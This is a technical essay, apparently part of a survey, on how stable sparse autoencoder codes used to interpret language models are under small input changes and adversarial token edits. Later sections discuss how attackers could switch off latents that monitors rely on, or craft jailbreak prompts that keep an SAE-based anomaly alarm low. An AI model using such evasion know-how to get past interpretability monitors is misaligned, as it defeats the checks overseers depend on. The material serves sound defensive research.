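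*AbsTopK* (2025) traces this difference between the encoders to the penalties they implicitly minimise. ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK all choose a latent value $z$ by balancing closeness to the pre-activation $u$ against a sparsity penalty. ReLU corresponds to the L1 penalty, in the limit where its weight goes to zero. JumpReLU and TopK correspond to the L0 penalty, which adds a fixed amount $\lambda$ for every active latent. Under L0, setting a latent to zero adds an error of $u^2/2$, while keeping it adds a penalty of $\lambda$. These are equal at $u = \sqrt{2\lambda}$, so the best value switches from 0 to $u$ there. An L1 penalty of weight $\lambda$ instead subtracts $\lambda$ from every active latent, so the value reaches zero gradually. JumpReLU avoids this shrinkage, but its output jumps at the threshold as a result.

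Under TopK, the jump happens when two latents tie for the last place. Take the same dictionary with $k = 1$, and let the encoder measure how far the activation points along each direction. At the activation $h = (0.894,\ 0.447)$, which has length one and lies halfway between $d_1$ and $d_3$, the scores are

$$d_1 \cdot h = 0.894, \qquad d_2 \cdot h = 0.447, \qquad d_3 \cdot h = 0.6 \times 0.894 + 0.8 \times 0.447 = 0.894 .$$

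A slight rotation towards $d_1$ gives the code $(0.894, 0, 0)$, which a reader sees as "law". A slight rotation towards $d_3$ gives $(0, 0, 0.894)$, which is "poison". Two activations on either side of the tie, separated by a tenth of a degree, are 0.0017 apart, while their codes are 1.26 apart, more than 700 times as far. Halving the angle doubles this ratio. A ReLU encoder with the same weights would have changed its code by at most 0.0025.

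The unexplained fraction is 0.2 on both sides of the tie. Using $d_1$, the reconstruction is $(0.894, 0)$ and misses the activation by $(0, 0.447)$. Using $d_3$, it is $(0.537, 0.716)$ and misses by $(0.358, -0.268)$. Both errors have a squared length of 0.2, which equals the unexplained fraction because $h$ has length one. In this example, the reconstruction error does not show that the explanation has changed.

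The reconstruction itself jumps by 0.8, so the SAE has no Lipschitz constant either. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (Gupte, Zhang and Khalili, 2026) relies on such a constant to study how an existing SAE is affected when somebody prunes the model, deleting some of its weights so that it needs fewer resources to run. The paper proves that if pruning moves an activation by $\delta$, the reconstruction error grows by at most $(1+L)\|\delta\|$, where $L$ is the SAE's Lipschitz constant. It justifies the assumption that $L$ exists for encoder functions such as ReLU. But its main experiments use the public Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, which have JumpReLU encoders, as *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) notes, so the proof doesn't apply to them.

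Their measurements can still follow the predicted pattern on average. If pre-activations are spread smoothly around the thresholds, halving the size of a random movement roughly halves the number of latents that cross a threshold, so the average change in the code shrinks in proportion. But an attacker can do better than the average by searching for an edit that moves the activation across a particular threshold.

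### Distance to the nearest switch

A TopK encoder is only unstable near a tie. Away from ties it keeps the same $k$ latents, and the code then changes no faster than it would under ReLU. An unselected latent $j$ can overtake a selected latent $i$ only if the movement closes the gap between their scores, and the shortest movement that does so has length

$$\frac{w_i \cdot h + b_i - w_j \cdot h - b_j}{\|w_i - w_j\|} .$$

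The distance to the nearest switch is the smallest of these lengths over all such pairs. At the activation $(1,0)$ with $k=1$, "law" scores 1 and "poison" 0.6, and the two directions differ by 0.894, so the activation must move by $0.4 / 0.894 = 0.447$ before "poison" can replace "law". At $(0.894, 0.447)$ the two scores are equal and the distance is zero. With $k=2$, both latents are active at that point, and the nearest switch, in which "medicine" replaces "law", is 0.316 away. For JumpReLU, the distance for one latent is the gap between its pre-activation and its threshold, divided by the length of its encoder row.

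An auditor can compute these distances without searching for an attack. But in a dictionary with many thousands of latents, the nearest switch will probably be close for most activations and will often involve a weak latent that no reader would notice. Computing the distance for the latents on which a conclusion depends would be more useful. The next section addresses the empirical question of how close real activations lie to such a switch.

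### What sparse-coding theory guarantees

Sparse coding, which expresses a signal with a few directions from a large dictionary, is much older than SAEs, and its theorists asked early on whether a little noise could change the resulting code. Babaie-Zadeh and Jutten (2010), in *On the stable recovery of the sparsest overcomplete representations*, recall that the sparsest exact code can be far too sensitive to noise. The usual remedy is to look for the sparsest code that reconstructs the signal to within a tolerance $\tau$.

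Donoho, Elad and Temlyakov (2006), in *Stable Recovery of Sparse Overcomplete Representations in the Presence of Noise*, proved that this code is stable under two conditions. The clean signal must be an exact combination of $k$ directions, and the directions must not be too similar. They measure similarity by the coherence $M$, the largest absolute inner product between any two directions of length one. If noise of length at most $\varepsilon$ disturbs the signal, $\tau \ge \varepsilon$, and

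$$k < \tfrac12\left(1 + \tfrac1M\right),$$

then the code recovered from the noisy signal differs from the true code by at most

$$\frac{\varepsilon + \tau}{\sqrt{1 - M(2k-1)}} .$$

The proof uses the difference between the two codes, which has at most $2k$ active latents because each code has at most $k$. When the directions are sufficiently different, no combination of $2k$ of them can nearly cancel out, so two codes with nearly the same reconstruction must be nearly the same.

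The TopK flip is consistent with this theorem. The small dictionary has a coherence of 0.8, so the condition allows one active latent. The activation at the tie is 0.447 from the nearest multiple of a single direction, and this distance counts as noise in the theorem. With $\varepsilon = \tau = 0.447$ the bound is 2, which is larger than the observed change of 1.26. The bound loosens as the unexplained part of the activation grows, so it guarantees little for an SAE with a large reconstruction error, even if its directions are very different.

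Trained dictionaries do not meet the coherence condition. In *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026) trained TopK SAEs on two language models and measured their coherence. The maximum was 0.99 on Pythia 70M, with 4,096 latents, and 1.000 to three decimal places on Llama 3.1 8B, with 131,072 latents. At 0.99 the theorem covers only codes with one active latent, but these SAEs used between 16 and 128. The maximum comes from the most similar pair, and the 90th percentile on Pythia 70M was about 0.33. But even a dictionary with a maximum of 0.33 would satisfy the condition only for codes with one or two active latents.

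Better training could not close this gap completely, because a large set of directions cannot all be nearly perpendicular in a small space. The Welch bounds, which Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026) use in *Superposition Without Interference?*, give a lower bound on the coherence. For 4,096 directions in the 512 dimensions of Pythia 70M, the bound is 0.041, so Donoho and colleagues' theorem could cover at most 12 active latents even in an ideal dictionary. For the Llama dictionary, the bound is 0.0154, only slightly below the 0.0159 that the coherence must stay under for the theorem to cover 32 active latents.

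A code that fails the condition may still be stable, because the theorem describes the worst case. Donoho and colleagues found in simulations that typical behaviour was far better than their bounds. Babaie-Zadeh and Jutten extended the guarantee to every code sparse enough to be provably unique. In their example of 1,000 directions in 500 dimensions, this raises the limit from 11 active latents to 250. But their constant is one divided by the length of the shortest vector that any $2k$ directions can form when their weight vector has length one. Two almost identical directions can nearly cancel, which makes the constant enormous. Instability between such a pair may not matter to a reader if both latents have the same label.

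Training can make directions less similar. Miller and colleagues fine-tuned a TopK SAE with 65,536 latents for Gemma 2 2B, with a penalty on the inner products between directions. Without the penalty, the directions did not tend to become perpendicular, and stronger penalties made them steadily less similar. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, did not fall significantly. But Miller and colleagues also fine-tuned the language model around the SAE, with all its information having to pass through the SAE, so their result doesn't show that an SAE could explain an unmodified model equally well under the same penalty.

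A guarantee can also rely on a gap at the individual input. Sulam, Muthukumar and Arora (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness of Supervised Sparse Coding*, studied codes that minimise

$$\tfrac12\|x - Dz\|^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1 ,$$

a problem known as the Lasso. At the minimum, every active direction has an inner product of size exactly $\lambda$ with the reconstruction error $x - Dz$, and inactive directions have at most $\lambda$. The encoder gap $\tau_s$ is the margin by which all but $s$ directions stay below $\lambda$. If the gap exceeds $2\nu$, then no change to $x$ of length up to $\nu$ can move the code by more than

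$$\frac{\nu}{\sqrt{1-\eta_s}},$$

where $\eta_s$ measures how far a combination of $s$ directions can depart from the length it would have if they were perpendicular. In the small dictionary, take $x = d_3$ and $\lambda = 0.1$. The Lasso code is $(0, 0, 0.9)$, the error is $0.1\,d_3$, and its inner products with the three directions are 0.06, 0.08 and 0.1. The gap for $s = 1$ is $0.1 - 0.08 = 0.02$, so the guarantee holds for changes shorter than 0.01.

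The gap is more practical than coherence because a defender can measure it on an ordinary input without knowing anything about the attack. Sulam and colleagues combined it with a classifier's margin to certify predictions. On synthetic data, no attack within the certified size changed a label. But this dictionary had 120 directions in 100 dimensions and a coherence of only 0.054. For handwritten digits, they used 256 directions in 784 dimensions, one per pixel, and a training penalty to keep the directions nearly perpendicular. An SAE has many times more directions than dimensions. Its encoder also doesn't solve the Lasso, so the theorem wouldn't apply to its codes even if the gap were large.

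Chaudhry and colleagues remove the need for incoherent directions by changing the training objective. They add a penalty $\lambda_2\|z\|^2$ on the squared length of the code, and they give each latent its own weight in the L1 penalty. With the dictionary and these weights fixed, they prove that the optimal codes for two activations satisfy

$$\|z^\dagger(h_1) - z^\dagger(h_2)\| \;\le\; \frac{1}{2\sqrt{2\lambda_2}}\,\|h_1 - h_2\| .$$

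The extra penalty works because it discourages long codes. Without it, two almost parallel directions with large opposing errors could trade places without worsening the reconstruction. In the experiments on Llama 3.1 8B, $\lambda_2$ is 0.0001, which makes the constant about 35. The activations have length one, so moving one by 3 per cent could still change its code by 1.06, about as much as replacing a code of length 0.75 with an entirely different one of the same length. Raising $\lambda_2$ tightens the bound, but if it is too high, the codes stop being sparse.

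This theorem covers the optimal code, but the SAE computes its code in a single pass through a ReLU encoder, whose Lipschitz constant is the spectral norm of its weights. Chaudhry and colleagues use the theorem mainly to argue that a stable target is easier for such an encoder to learn. On Llama, their SAE left far fewer latents permanently inactive than TopK did, but with about 128 active latents it explained 47 per cent of the variance in the activations, compared with 66 per cent for TopK. They did not test whether their SAE resisted altered inputs.

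### Gradients taken over latents

Researchers also use SAEs to trace how a model reaches its output. They draw feature circuits, diagrams that show which latents influence which later latents or the output, and they often estimate the influence with a gradient. This brings back the weakness of attribution maps. Let $m(z)$ be the model's output when the rest of the network continues from the reconstruction, with the reconstruction error added back and held constant. The gradient-times-input score of latent $i$ is then

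$$z_i\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial z_i} = z_i\; d_i \cdot \nabla_h m ,$$

where $\nabla_h m$ is the gradient of the output with respect to the activation. The code can be perfectly stable while $\nabla_h m$ swings.

Suppose one latent affects the output through the rippled function from the start of this section, $m(z) = z + 0.001\sin(1000z)$. At $z = 0.999$ the slope and the score are both about 2. At $z = 1.002$ they are both about 0. The sparse code is almost the same at both points, but the latent would disappear from the circuit at the second. Ablation, which switches the latent off and measures the change in output, avoids this problem because it compares two output values. The output falls by 0.999 in the first case and 1.002 in the second. However, ablation takes one extra run of the model for each latent, so researchers with thousands of latents prefer gradients.

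When the target is a latent in a later SAE, that SAE's encoder adds jumps of its own. A latent just below the TopK cutoff has zero value and zero gradient, so the circuit shows nothing leading to it, although a slight push would activate it. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) uses a first-order approximation to predict the later encoder's pre-selection scores. Each prediction has an error band, and a latent's selection can differ from the prediction only if its score lies within the band around the cutoff. In checks on one of the paper's own SAE runs and a public pair of SAEs for Pythia 70M, no latent outside the band changed state. The band is not yet a guarantee, because its width depends on a Lipschitz constant for the layers between the SAEs, and estimating that constant by sampling can only underestimate it. The interventions in these checks were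 also on sampled latents, whereas an attacker would look for the places where those layers are most nonlinear.

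## How far do small input changes move the codes of real dictionaries?

Changing one word of a short text can replace most of the latents in its code. When Li and colleagues (EACL, March 2026) swapped a word for a synonym, roughly 70 per cent of the most active latents stayed the same. When they chose the word to change the code as much as possible, only 20 to 30 per cent stayed the same. These experiments don't show whether the SAE's encoder is fragile or the model's activation really changed. Later tests with paraphrases help answer that question because they record how close each latent was to switching off.

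### Attacks with a single token

Li and colleagues tested public SAEs for three language models. The SAEs for Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B have JumpReLU encoders and between 16,000 and 131,000 latents. The one for Llama 3 8B has a TopK encoder and 131,000 latents. The texts came from four collections, each containing two contrasting kinds of text: harmful and harmless instructions, business and sports headlines, favourable and unfavourable film reviews, and sentences about the arts and about science. For each combination of collection, model and SAE, they selected 200 pairs, each with one text to attack and one unrelated text to imitate. Before the attack, the codes of the two texts in a pair shared less than 30 per cent of their active latents, or less than 35 per cent for the smaller Gemma model.

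They added "The previous sentence is about" after every text and took the code at the last token, where the model has to summarize the text. The attacker makes a single edit to the text itself and never touches that last token, so its code changes only because the model carries information forward from the edited token.

One token is a small edit to a 30-token sentence, but it is a fifth of a five-token headline. However, the test also put the attacker at a disadvantage, because Li and colleagues attacked every position in a text separately and averaged the results, whereas a real attacker would use whichever position worked best.

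The untargeted attack on whole codes cut the overlap with the original code to between 20 and 30 per cent. For example, replacing "Depot" with "UITableView", a term from iPhone programming, in the headline "Office Depot Sees Profit Below Views" left an overlap of 23.8 per cent. The targeted attack nearly doubled the overlap with the code of an unrelated text. For example, replacing "sales" with "defenses" in "Federated sales decline in August" raised the overlap with the code of a headline about a runner from 27.1 to 61.3 per cent.

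Li and colleagues tested attacks on single latents by picking five targets for each task. In the targeted version, these were latents that were strongly active on one of the two texts and inactive on the other. The attacks manipulated over 60 per cent of the selected latents, and about 90 per cent when the goal was to switch them off. In the untargeted version, the attacker also tried to switch on the latents that were least active on the text, which consistently failed. Li and colleagues think most of these latents are dead, meaning that no input activates them.

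They also attacked a few latents with clear labels on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing SAEs. One is active on verbs such as "hurled" and "fled". In a sentence about a man who was stabbed several times and hurled a radio against a post, changing "several" to "Mesozoic" switched the latent off at the word "hurled". The verb was still there, so anyone relying on the label would have drawn a false conclusion. They chose these examples and give no success rate for them.

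### How much of this a synonym would do

To measure the effect of ordinary rewording, Li and colleagues had a language model write 50 versions of a text, each with one token replaced by a synonym. Their codes' average overlap with the original code ranged from 66.2 per cent for Llama 3 8B to 73.4 per cent for the smallest Gemma SAE. The attack should therefore be judged against this baseline rather than against 100 per cent, since a harmless substitution would have removed about 30 of the 70 to 80 percentage points that the attacker removed.

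No synonym changed the state of any selected single latent in any model. The latents targeted for switching off were the most active ones, so the synonyms must have replaced mainly weaker latents, and a reader who looks only at the top few may hardly notice the change. The attack is more visible. In one example from the study, only two of the five strongest latents kept their places.

These experiments lack a control with a random, unrelated word. "UITableView" would be out of place in any business headline, so without that control we can't tell how much of the damage comes from the attacker's choice of word and how much from adding any unrelated word.

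### Did the activation stay the same?

Li and colleagues conclude that their attacks hardly affect the model's own activations. Their main evidence comes from linear probes, which are classifiers that take a weighted sum of an activation's coordinates and compare it with a threshold. Each probe detected one broad property: whether an instruction was harmful, a headline was about business, a review was favourable, or a sentence was about the arts. Every probe was at least 90 per cent accurate on the original texts. On 600 attacked texts per probe, the share in which the probe missed the property rose by between 0 and 4.5 percentage points. The largest rise, about 27 more misses, was for film reviews on Gemma 2 2B.

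This shows that the broad property survived, but we learn little from it about the rest of the activation, because a weighted sum depends on only one direction and the activations of Llama 3 8B have 4,096 dimensions. For example, with the small dictionary of "law", "medicine" and "poison" from before, a TopK encoder that keeps one latent gives the activation $(0.6, 0.8)$ the code $(0,0,1)$, which is "poison", and the activation $(0.6, 0)$ the code $(0.6,0,0)$, which is "law". A probe that reads only the first coordinate outputs 0.6 for both, although the activation has moved by 0.8. Both codes reconstruct their activations exactly, so the encoder made no mistake.

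This is a weaker condition than the nearly fixed output required in attacks on attribution maps. A code explains an activation, so the equivalent condition would be that the activation hardly changes. The probes test only one yes-or-no property, and only after the attack. Li and colleagues also read the models' short summaries of some original and altered texts. The summaries sometimes differed but rarely reflected the inserted token, which is encouraging but informal evidence.

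Replacing a token can also change the meaning in ways a broad probe would miss. Without "Depot", the headline no longer names the company whose profit it reports. In another attack, a symbol replaced "racial" in a sentence about a dissertation on racial identity, and the targeted latent fell from 10th place to 6,148th. If that latent responds to race, the drop correctly reflects the change in the sentence.

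The success against single latents suggests that the activations moved. For example, a JumpReLU latent with an encoder row of length one, a threshold of 0.9 and a pre-activation of 3 switches off only if the activation moves by at least 2.1. The latents that were most active on a text were presumably well above their thresholds, and synonyms never switched them off. A success rate of about 90 per cent therefore can't come mainly from activations that were already close to a threshold.

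Two further results suggest the same. First, untargeted attacks on whole codes worked better in deeper layers. Li and colleagues' explanation is that small edits can cause disproportionate changes in the activations there, which is hard to reconcile with their claim that the activations hardly change. Second, altered texts made for one model also worked on other models, though less well. Because the SAEs of different models have different latents, the altered text is a more likely common cause than a defect in one encoder.

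Measuring how far the activation moves would help distinguish a fragile encoder from a real change in the activation. For each altered text, a researcher could record the relative movement $\|h'-h\|/\|h\|$ and the change in the code, then find pairs of ordinary texts whose activations are equally far apart. If the attack changes the code much more than ordinary pairs do at that distance, the encoder is fragile in the directions the attacker found. If the changes are similar, the code reflects a real change in the model. Random movements of the same length would be a poor comparison, because almost any meaningful edit would look like an attack beside them. In $n$ dimensions, a random movement $\delta$ typically changes a pre-activation by about $\|w_i\|\|\delta\|/\sqrt n$, where $w_i$ is the latent's encoder row. For Llama 3 8B, this is only 1/64 of the change produced by an equally long movement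 along $w_i$.

The cause may not matter to someone who uses latents to monitor a model. If a latent for harmful requests switches off and the model still carries out the request, the monitor has failed. Li and colleagues did not test whether the models still did what the altered instructions asked. The share of instructions that their harmfulness probes missed rose by at most 2.3 percentage points under attack. This makes the probes look more dependable than single latents, but the attacks targeted the SAE, not the probes.

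### Paraphrases and the distance to the cutoff

In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested how easily SAE latents switch off when a text is paraphrased without an attacker. They trained TopK SAEs on GPT-2 small. GPT-4o paraphrased each text, and people checked that the meaning was the same. The researchers then measured each latent's sensitivity, which is the probability that a latent active on the original is also active on the paraphrase. They compared SAEs on 148 pairs of texts and kept another 1,712 pairs for confirmation.

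Common latents, active at least half the time, were very stable, with a sensitivity of 0.956 or more in the main comparison. Rare latents, active between 0.5 and 5 per cent of the time, were less stable, with a sensitivity of 0.650 in an SAE with 3,072 latents and $k=32$, and 0.585 in one with 12,288 latents and $k=128$. When Huang and colleagues varied $k$ and the number of latents separately, raising $k$ from 32 to 128 lowered the sensitivity of rare latents from 0.645 to 0.497, while quadrupling the number of latents made almost no difference.

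A larger $k$ moves the cutoff down the ranking, where the scores lie closer together. The last selected latent and the first rejected one were less than 0.01 apart in about 10 per cent of cases with $k=32$, and in 54 per cent with $k=128$. Such a near-tie puts only the weakest selected latent at risk, so Huang and colleagues also measured how far each active latent's score was above the cutoff, and sorted the latents into eight equal groups by this margin. Under the paraphrase, 94 per cent of latents dropped out in the group nearest the cutoff, with margins up to 0.156, compared with 0.6 per cent in the farthest group, with margins above 4.47. Half of the active latents had margins below 0.875, and about half dropped out across all eight groups.

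Few of these latents seem to have dropped out because a tiny movement broke a near-tie. In the nearest group, the average rank went from 120 to 156, far beyond the cutoff at 128. Rewording a whole text presumably moves the activation a lot. We can't calculate how far it would have needed to move for the latents to drop out, because converting a margin into a distance requires the lengths of the differences between encoder rows, which Huang and colleagues do not report.

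The pattern also held for a public JumpReLU SAE on Gemma 2 9B. Of the tenth of active latents closest to their thresholds, 62 per cent dropped out, compared with 1.5 per cent of the farthest tenth and about a quarter overall. A latent far above its threshold is therefore likely to survive rewording, but it may not survive an attack, since Li and colleagues could usually switch off even the most active latents.

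The sensitivity figures are hard to interpret because Huang and colleagues averaged the activations of all the tokens in a text before encoding them, although the SAEs had learned to reconstruct the activations of single tokens. In a separate check, 69 per cent of the rare latents active on a text stayed active on its paraphrase, but 45 per cent were also active on a paraphrase of some other text. Much of the measured stability therefore does not depend on meaning.

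The same check weakens the case for their repair, a training penalty that keeps the latents active on a text ahead of their closest competitors on its paraphrase. On the confirmation texts, the repair raised the sensitivity of rare latents from 0.467 to 0.555 with almost no increase in reconstruction error. But in the separate check, activity on unrelated paraphrases rose from 45 to 51 per cent, nearly as large a rise as on true paraphrases. On Gemma 2 9B, the repair did not help. Forcing a wider gap at the cutoff quadrupled the reconstruction error and made rare latents less stable.

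Latents look more reliable in an earlier study by Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*. They gave a language model 15 passages on which a latent was active, had it write ten similar ones, and counted how many activated the latent. For Gemma Scope SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, the average share was between 0.92 and 0.94 with 65,000 latents, and between 0.85 and 0.87 with a million. Few of the failures were due to poorly written passages. Annotators who did not know where a passage came from judged 79 per cent of the passages that failed to activate a latent to be indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83 per cent of actual examples. Latents with convincing labels can also be unreliable. Of 1,347 latents that scored at least 0.9 for interpretability, 82 were active on half or fewer of the new passages.

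These averages are probably too favourable. Tian and colleagues left out rare latents, as well as latents that often switched off when their examples were cut to ten tokens on either side. Cutting distant context is itself a mild change to the input, so the second criterion removed many of the least stable latents. Together, the two criteria excluded 79 per cent of latents in the SAEs with a million latents.

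The two studies disagree about the cause of instability. Tian and colleagues found that wider SAEs were less stable and that SAEs with more active latents per token were more stable. Huang and colleagues found that width had almost no effect and that more active latents made SAEs less stable. They looked at rare latents on averaged activations, in much smaller SAEs, so both results may be correct. In their one comparison at a larger size, on Gemma 2 9B, widening the SAE from 16,384 to 65,536 latents at the same $k$ did lower sensitivity slightly, from 0.672 to 0.647.

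### Changes that should appear in the code

A code should change when the meaning does, and ideally only in the relevant part. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, tested this with 200 sequences in which they put up to five adjectives before a noun. A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so the latents for "shovel" should stay active while latents for "yellow" also become active. In artificial data with known features, sufficiently wide SAEs behaved much like this. In language models, the change in the active latents did not match people's sense of how much the concept had changed. A TopK SAE cannot pass the test, because every new latent has to displace an old one.

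Bolik and colleagues also check whether the pre-activation of each lost latent is near zero or strongly negative, which would help to interpret attacks. A slight movement could explain a value near zero if the latent had been only weakly active, but a strongly negative value means that the activation has moved well past the point where the latent switches off. In a related experiment on single words, the overlap between codes followed the similarity of the model's activations more closely than it followed people's judgements of which examples were typical of a category. This again suggests that when a code is surprising, the activation it encodes is often surprising too.

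A code can also fail in the opposite way, by staying the same when it should change. *A Symmetry-Matching Approach to Blind-Spot Reduction in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes cases where changing a number matters for the task but hardly changes the code. An attacker could exploit such a blind spot without changing the explanation, and a test that measures only stability would score the unchanged code as a success.

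In image models, there is evidence that SAE codes change under attacks that change the model's answer. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) slightly altered each of 10,000 images so that CLIP, a model that matches images with text, misclassified it. They then replaced CLIP's activations with SAE reconstructions, one layer at a time. In three of the four layers tested, only 1 or 2 per cent of the altered images returned to the correct class. In the last layer 11 per cent did, but there the SAE also lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 100 to 86 per cent. Since the reconstructions preserved most of the attack's effect, the codes must have changed. Stevinson and colleagues call this work preliminary and compare the codes themselves only in plots.

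*Beyond Semantics* (2026) scores the latents of SAEs for three CLIP models by how much they depend on context. Most latents score low, but a distinct group scores high. An auditor could use such scores to decide which latents to rely on, though an attacker may still be able to change a latent that is stable across ordinary images.

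## Does reconstruction error protect a code against manipulation?

Reconstruction error gives a code some protection that attribution maps lack. A code has to reconstruct the whole activation from a few latents, so an attacker can't choose one freely, and hiding a strong latent usually raises the error. But real SAEs leave part of each activation unexplained, which lets an attacker swap weaker latents without changing the error. Defenders can also use the error to detect unusual inputs or an altered model. It rises with random typos and should rise after a random change of coordinates, but an attacker who plans around it has several ways to keep it low.

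### One equation or thousands

Completeness fixes only the sum of the integrated gradients scores, so 999 scores remain free for an image with 1,000 pixel values. It doesn't limit the size of the scores either, because they can be negative. For example, (1, 0) and (1000, −999) both sum to 1.

An exact code has to satisfy one equation for each coordinate of the activation, which is 4,096 equations for Llama 3.1 8B. Without sparsity, a dictionary with 131,072 latents would have 131,072 unknowns, so a typical activation would have infinitely many exact codes. If only 64 latents may be active, each choice of 64 gives only 64 unknowns for the same 4,096 equations, and almost no choice has an exact solution.

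Trained SAEs don't meet such a strict condition. They come close, and how close they come decides how much freedom an attacker has. Suppose two activations $h$ and $h'$ have reconstructions $\hat h$ and $\hat h'$, with errors $e = h - \hat h$ and $e' = h' - \hat h'$. Subtracting one equation from the other gives

$$\hat h - \hat h' = (h - h') - (e - e'),$$

and therefore

$$\|\hat h - \hat h'\| \;\le\; \|h - h'\| + \|e\| + \|e'\| .$$

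The reconstructions from two codes can differ by at most the change in the activation plus the lengths of the two errors. The derivation doesn't depend on the encoder, so this limit holds even for discontinuous encoders. In the earlier example of a tie between "law" and "poison", the activation hardly changed and each error had length 0.447, so the limit was just under 0.9, and the reconstruction changed by 0.8.

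### How much room the error leaves

Take an activation of length 1 with an unexplained fraction of 0.2, and a code with 50 active latents. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the latents have equal values and mutually perpendicular directions. The squared lengths of perpendicular contributions add up, so each latent accounts for $0.8/50 = 0.016$ of the activation's squared length. The unexplained 0.2 has room for 12 more contributions of that size.

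Suppose the unexplained part does contain 12 such contributions, along 12 other dictionary directions. The activation then has 62 equal components, and any 50 of them make a code with an unexplained fraction of 0.2. Two of these codes can differ in 12 of their 50 latents and still have the same error.

The general inequality is looser still. Swapping $s$ latents moves the reconstruction by a squared distance of $2s \times 0.016$. The inequality allows a squared distance of up to $(2\sqrt{0.2})^2 = 0.8$, so it excludes only swaps of more than 25 latents. This limit is higher than 12 because the inequality also covers an activation exactly midway between the two reconstructions. With a swap of 25 latents, such an activation would have a squared length of 0.6, so it can't be the activation in this example.

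The same arithmetic gives the following results for other errors, again with 50 equal latents.

| Unexplained fraction | Latents that can change at the same error | Largest swap the inequality permits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.10 | 5 | 11 |
| 0.20 | 12 | 25 |
| 0.34 | 25 | all 50 |

The inequality excludes nothing when the unexplained fraction is one third or more. The TopK SAE that Chaudhry and colleagues trained on Llama 3.1 8B left about 0.34 unexplained.

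These numbers are illustrative and don't describe any trained SAE. Real latents have unequal values and overlapping directions. The unexplained part also may not lie along any dictionary direction, which would leave no latents to swap in. An attacker who controls only the input can't pick which 50 of the 62 components to keep, because the encoder does that. But when the 62 scores are nearly equal, a tiny change in the activation can change which 50 a TopK encoder keeps. Someone who controls the SAE can choose them directly.

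Reconstruction error protects strong latents much better than weak ones. If a latent accounts for a quarter of the squared length and no other direction overlaps with it, every code that omits it has an unexplained fraction of at least 0.25, however well it reconstructs the rest. Removing a latent that accounts for 0.002 can raise the unexplained fraction only from 0.200 to 0.202, which is a problem if a reader is watching for that latent.

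All of this holds for a fixed activation. Reconstruction error doesn't limit how far an attacker can move the activation itself, which is presumably how Li and colleagues switched off strong latents. If an altered text produces a different activation and the SAE reconstructs it well, the error stays low even when the code has changed completely.

### When directions nearly coincide

The inequality limits the distance between reconstructions, but a reader sees the codes. When all the directions are perpendicular, the two distances are equal and the limit carries over. When two directions have an inner product of $c$, exchanging one latent for the other at the same value moves the code

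$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-c}}$$

times as far as it moves the reconstruction. At $c = 0.99$, the highest value that Chaudhry and colleagues measured on Pythia 70M, the factor is 10. If the latent has a value of 0.5, the code moves by 0.71 and the reconstruction by only 0.07. On an activation of length 1, this typically adds about 0.005 to the unexplained fraction. On Llama 3.1 8B, the closest pair had an inner product of 1.000 to three decimal places, which makes the factor more than 40.

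Swapping two nearly identical directions does no harm if their labels agree, but low reconstruction error doesn't guarantee that they will. An attacker also doesn't need a nearly parallel pair. In the small dictionary from before, "law" and "medicine" together replace "poison" with no error, although their inner products with the "poison" direction are only 0.6 and 0.8.

A defender could train the directions to be less similar, as Miller and colleagues did, but their penalty mainly lowers the average similarity. Comparing all 65,536 directions at every training step would have taken too much computation, so they compared a random 1,024 each time. Any given pair was therefore penalized in only about one step in 4,000. The directions can end up closer to perpendicular on average while a few pairs remain close, and an attacker needs only those few pairs.

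### An alarm for unusual inputs

An SAE learns to rebuild ordinary activations. A strange input might therefore produce an activation that it rebuilds badly, or one that takes an unusual set of latents. Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, combine the two signs into an energy score:

$$F(h) = \frac{\|h - \hat h\|^2}{s} + \sum_i z_i \log\frac{1-p_i}{p_i}.$$

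Here $s$ is the median reconstruction error on the SAE's training data, and $p_i$ is the share of training activations on which latent $i$ is active. The sum gives rare latents more weight. With natural logarithms, a latent active on one activation in 10,000 has a weight of 9.2, one active on 1 per cent has a weight of 4.6, and one active on half has a weight of zero. Latents active on more than half have negative weights, so an attacker could offset a rare latent by strengthening a common one.

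Suresh and colleagues first tested the score on a small language model with 25 million parameters. They trained it only on simple children's stories without spelling mistakes, so any typo would be new to it. Then they put a random typo into a chosen share of the words. With typos in 80 per cent of the words, the score separated altered from clean texts almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.999. The AUC is the probability that a random altered text scores higher than a random clean one. With typos in 20 per cent, it was 0.815. These figures are for the combined score, so they don't show how much reconstruction error contributed.

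An alarm of this kind doesn't need an SAE. The Mahalanobis distance, an older statistic that measures how far an activation lies from the average relative to how much ordinary activations vary, did only slightly worse than the energy score on the same two tests, with AUCs of 0.982 and 0.762.

A high score also doesn't mean that somebody has tampered with the input. The average was 528 for clean stories, 569 for stories with typos in half the words, and 600 for Shakespeare, so a monitor that flagged the typos would also flag Shakespeare. Fewer inputs are unusual for a large model trained on most of the internet. On Llama 3.1 8B, typos in 80 per cent of the words raised the average from 772 to 859, and the scores of clean and altered texts overlapped more than in the small model.

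The evidence on jailbreaks, prompts written to make a model ignore its safety training, is weaker. Suresh and colleagues ran 9,938 jailbreak prompts from an existing collection on Llama 3.1 8B, and 46 per cent of them succeeded. The successful prompts activated more latents at the last token than the unsuccessful ones. A classifier using only this count told the two groups apart with 67.8 per cent accuracy, while always guessing "unsuccessful" would have been right about 54 per cent of the time. The test didn't use reconstruction error. It also compared jailbreaks only with other jailbreaks, so it doesn't show how often the classifier would flag ordinary prompts. The count is useless for a TopK SAE, which activates about the same number of latents on every input, so Suresh and colleagues used only SAEs trained with an L1 penalty.

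The typos were random and the jailbreak prompts came from a public collection, so neither was chosen to keep the score low. An attacker who knew about the alarm could look for a prompt that gets a harmful answer and also has a normal score. In the small model, an alarm set two standard deviations above the average let 97.7 per cent of clean texts through, so a disguised prompt could score anywhere in the wide range below that threshold.

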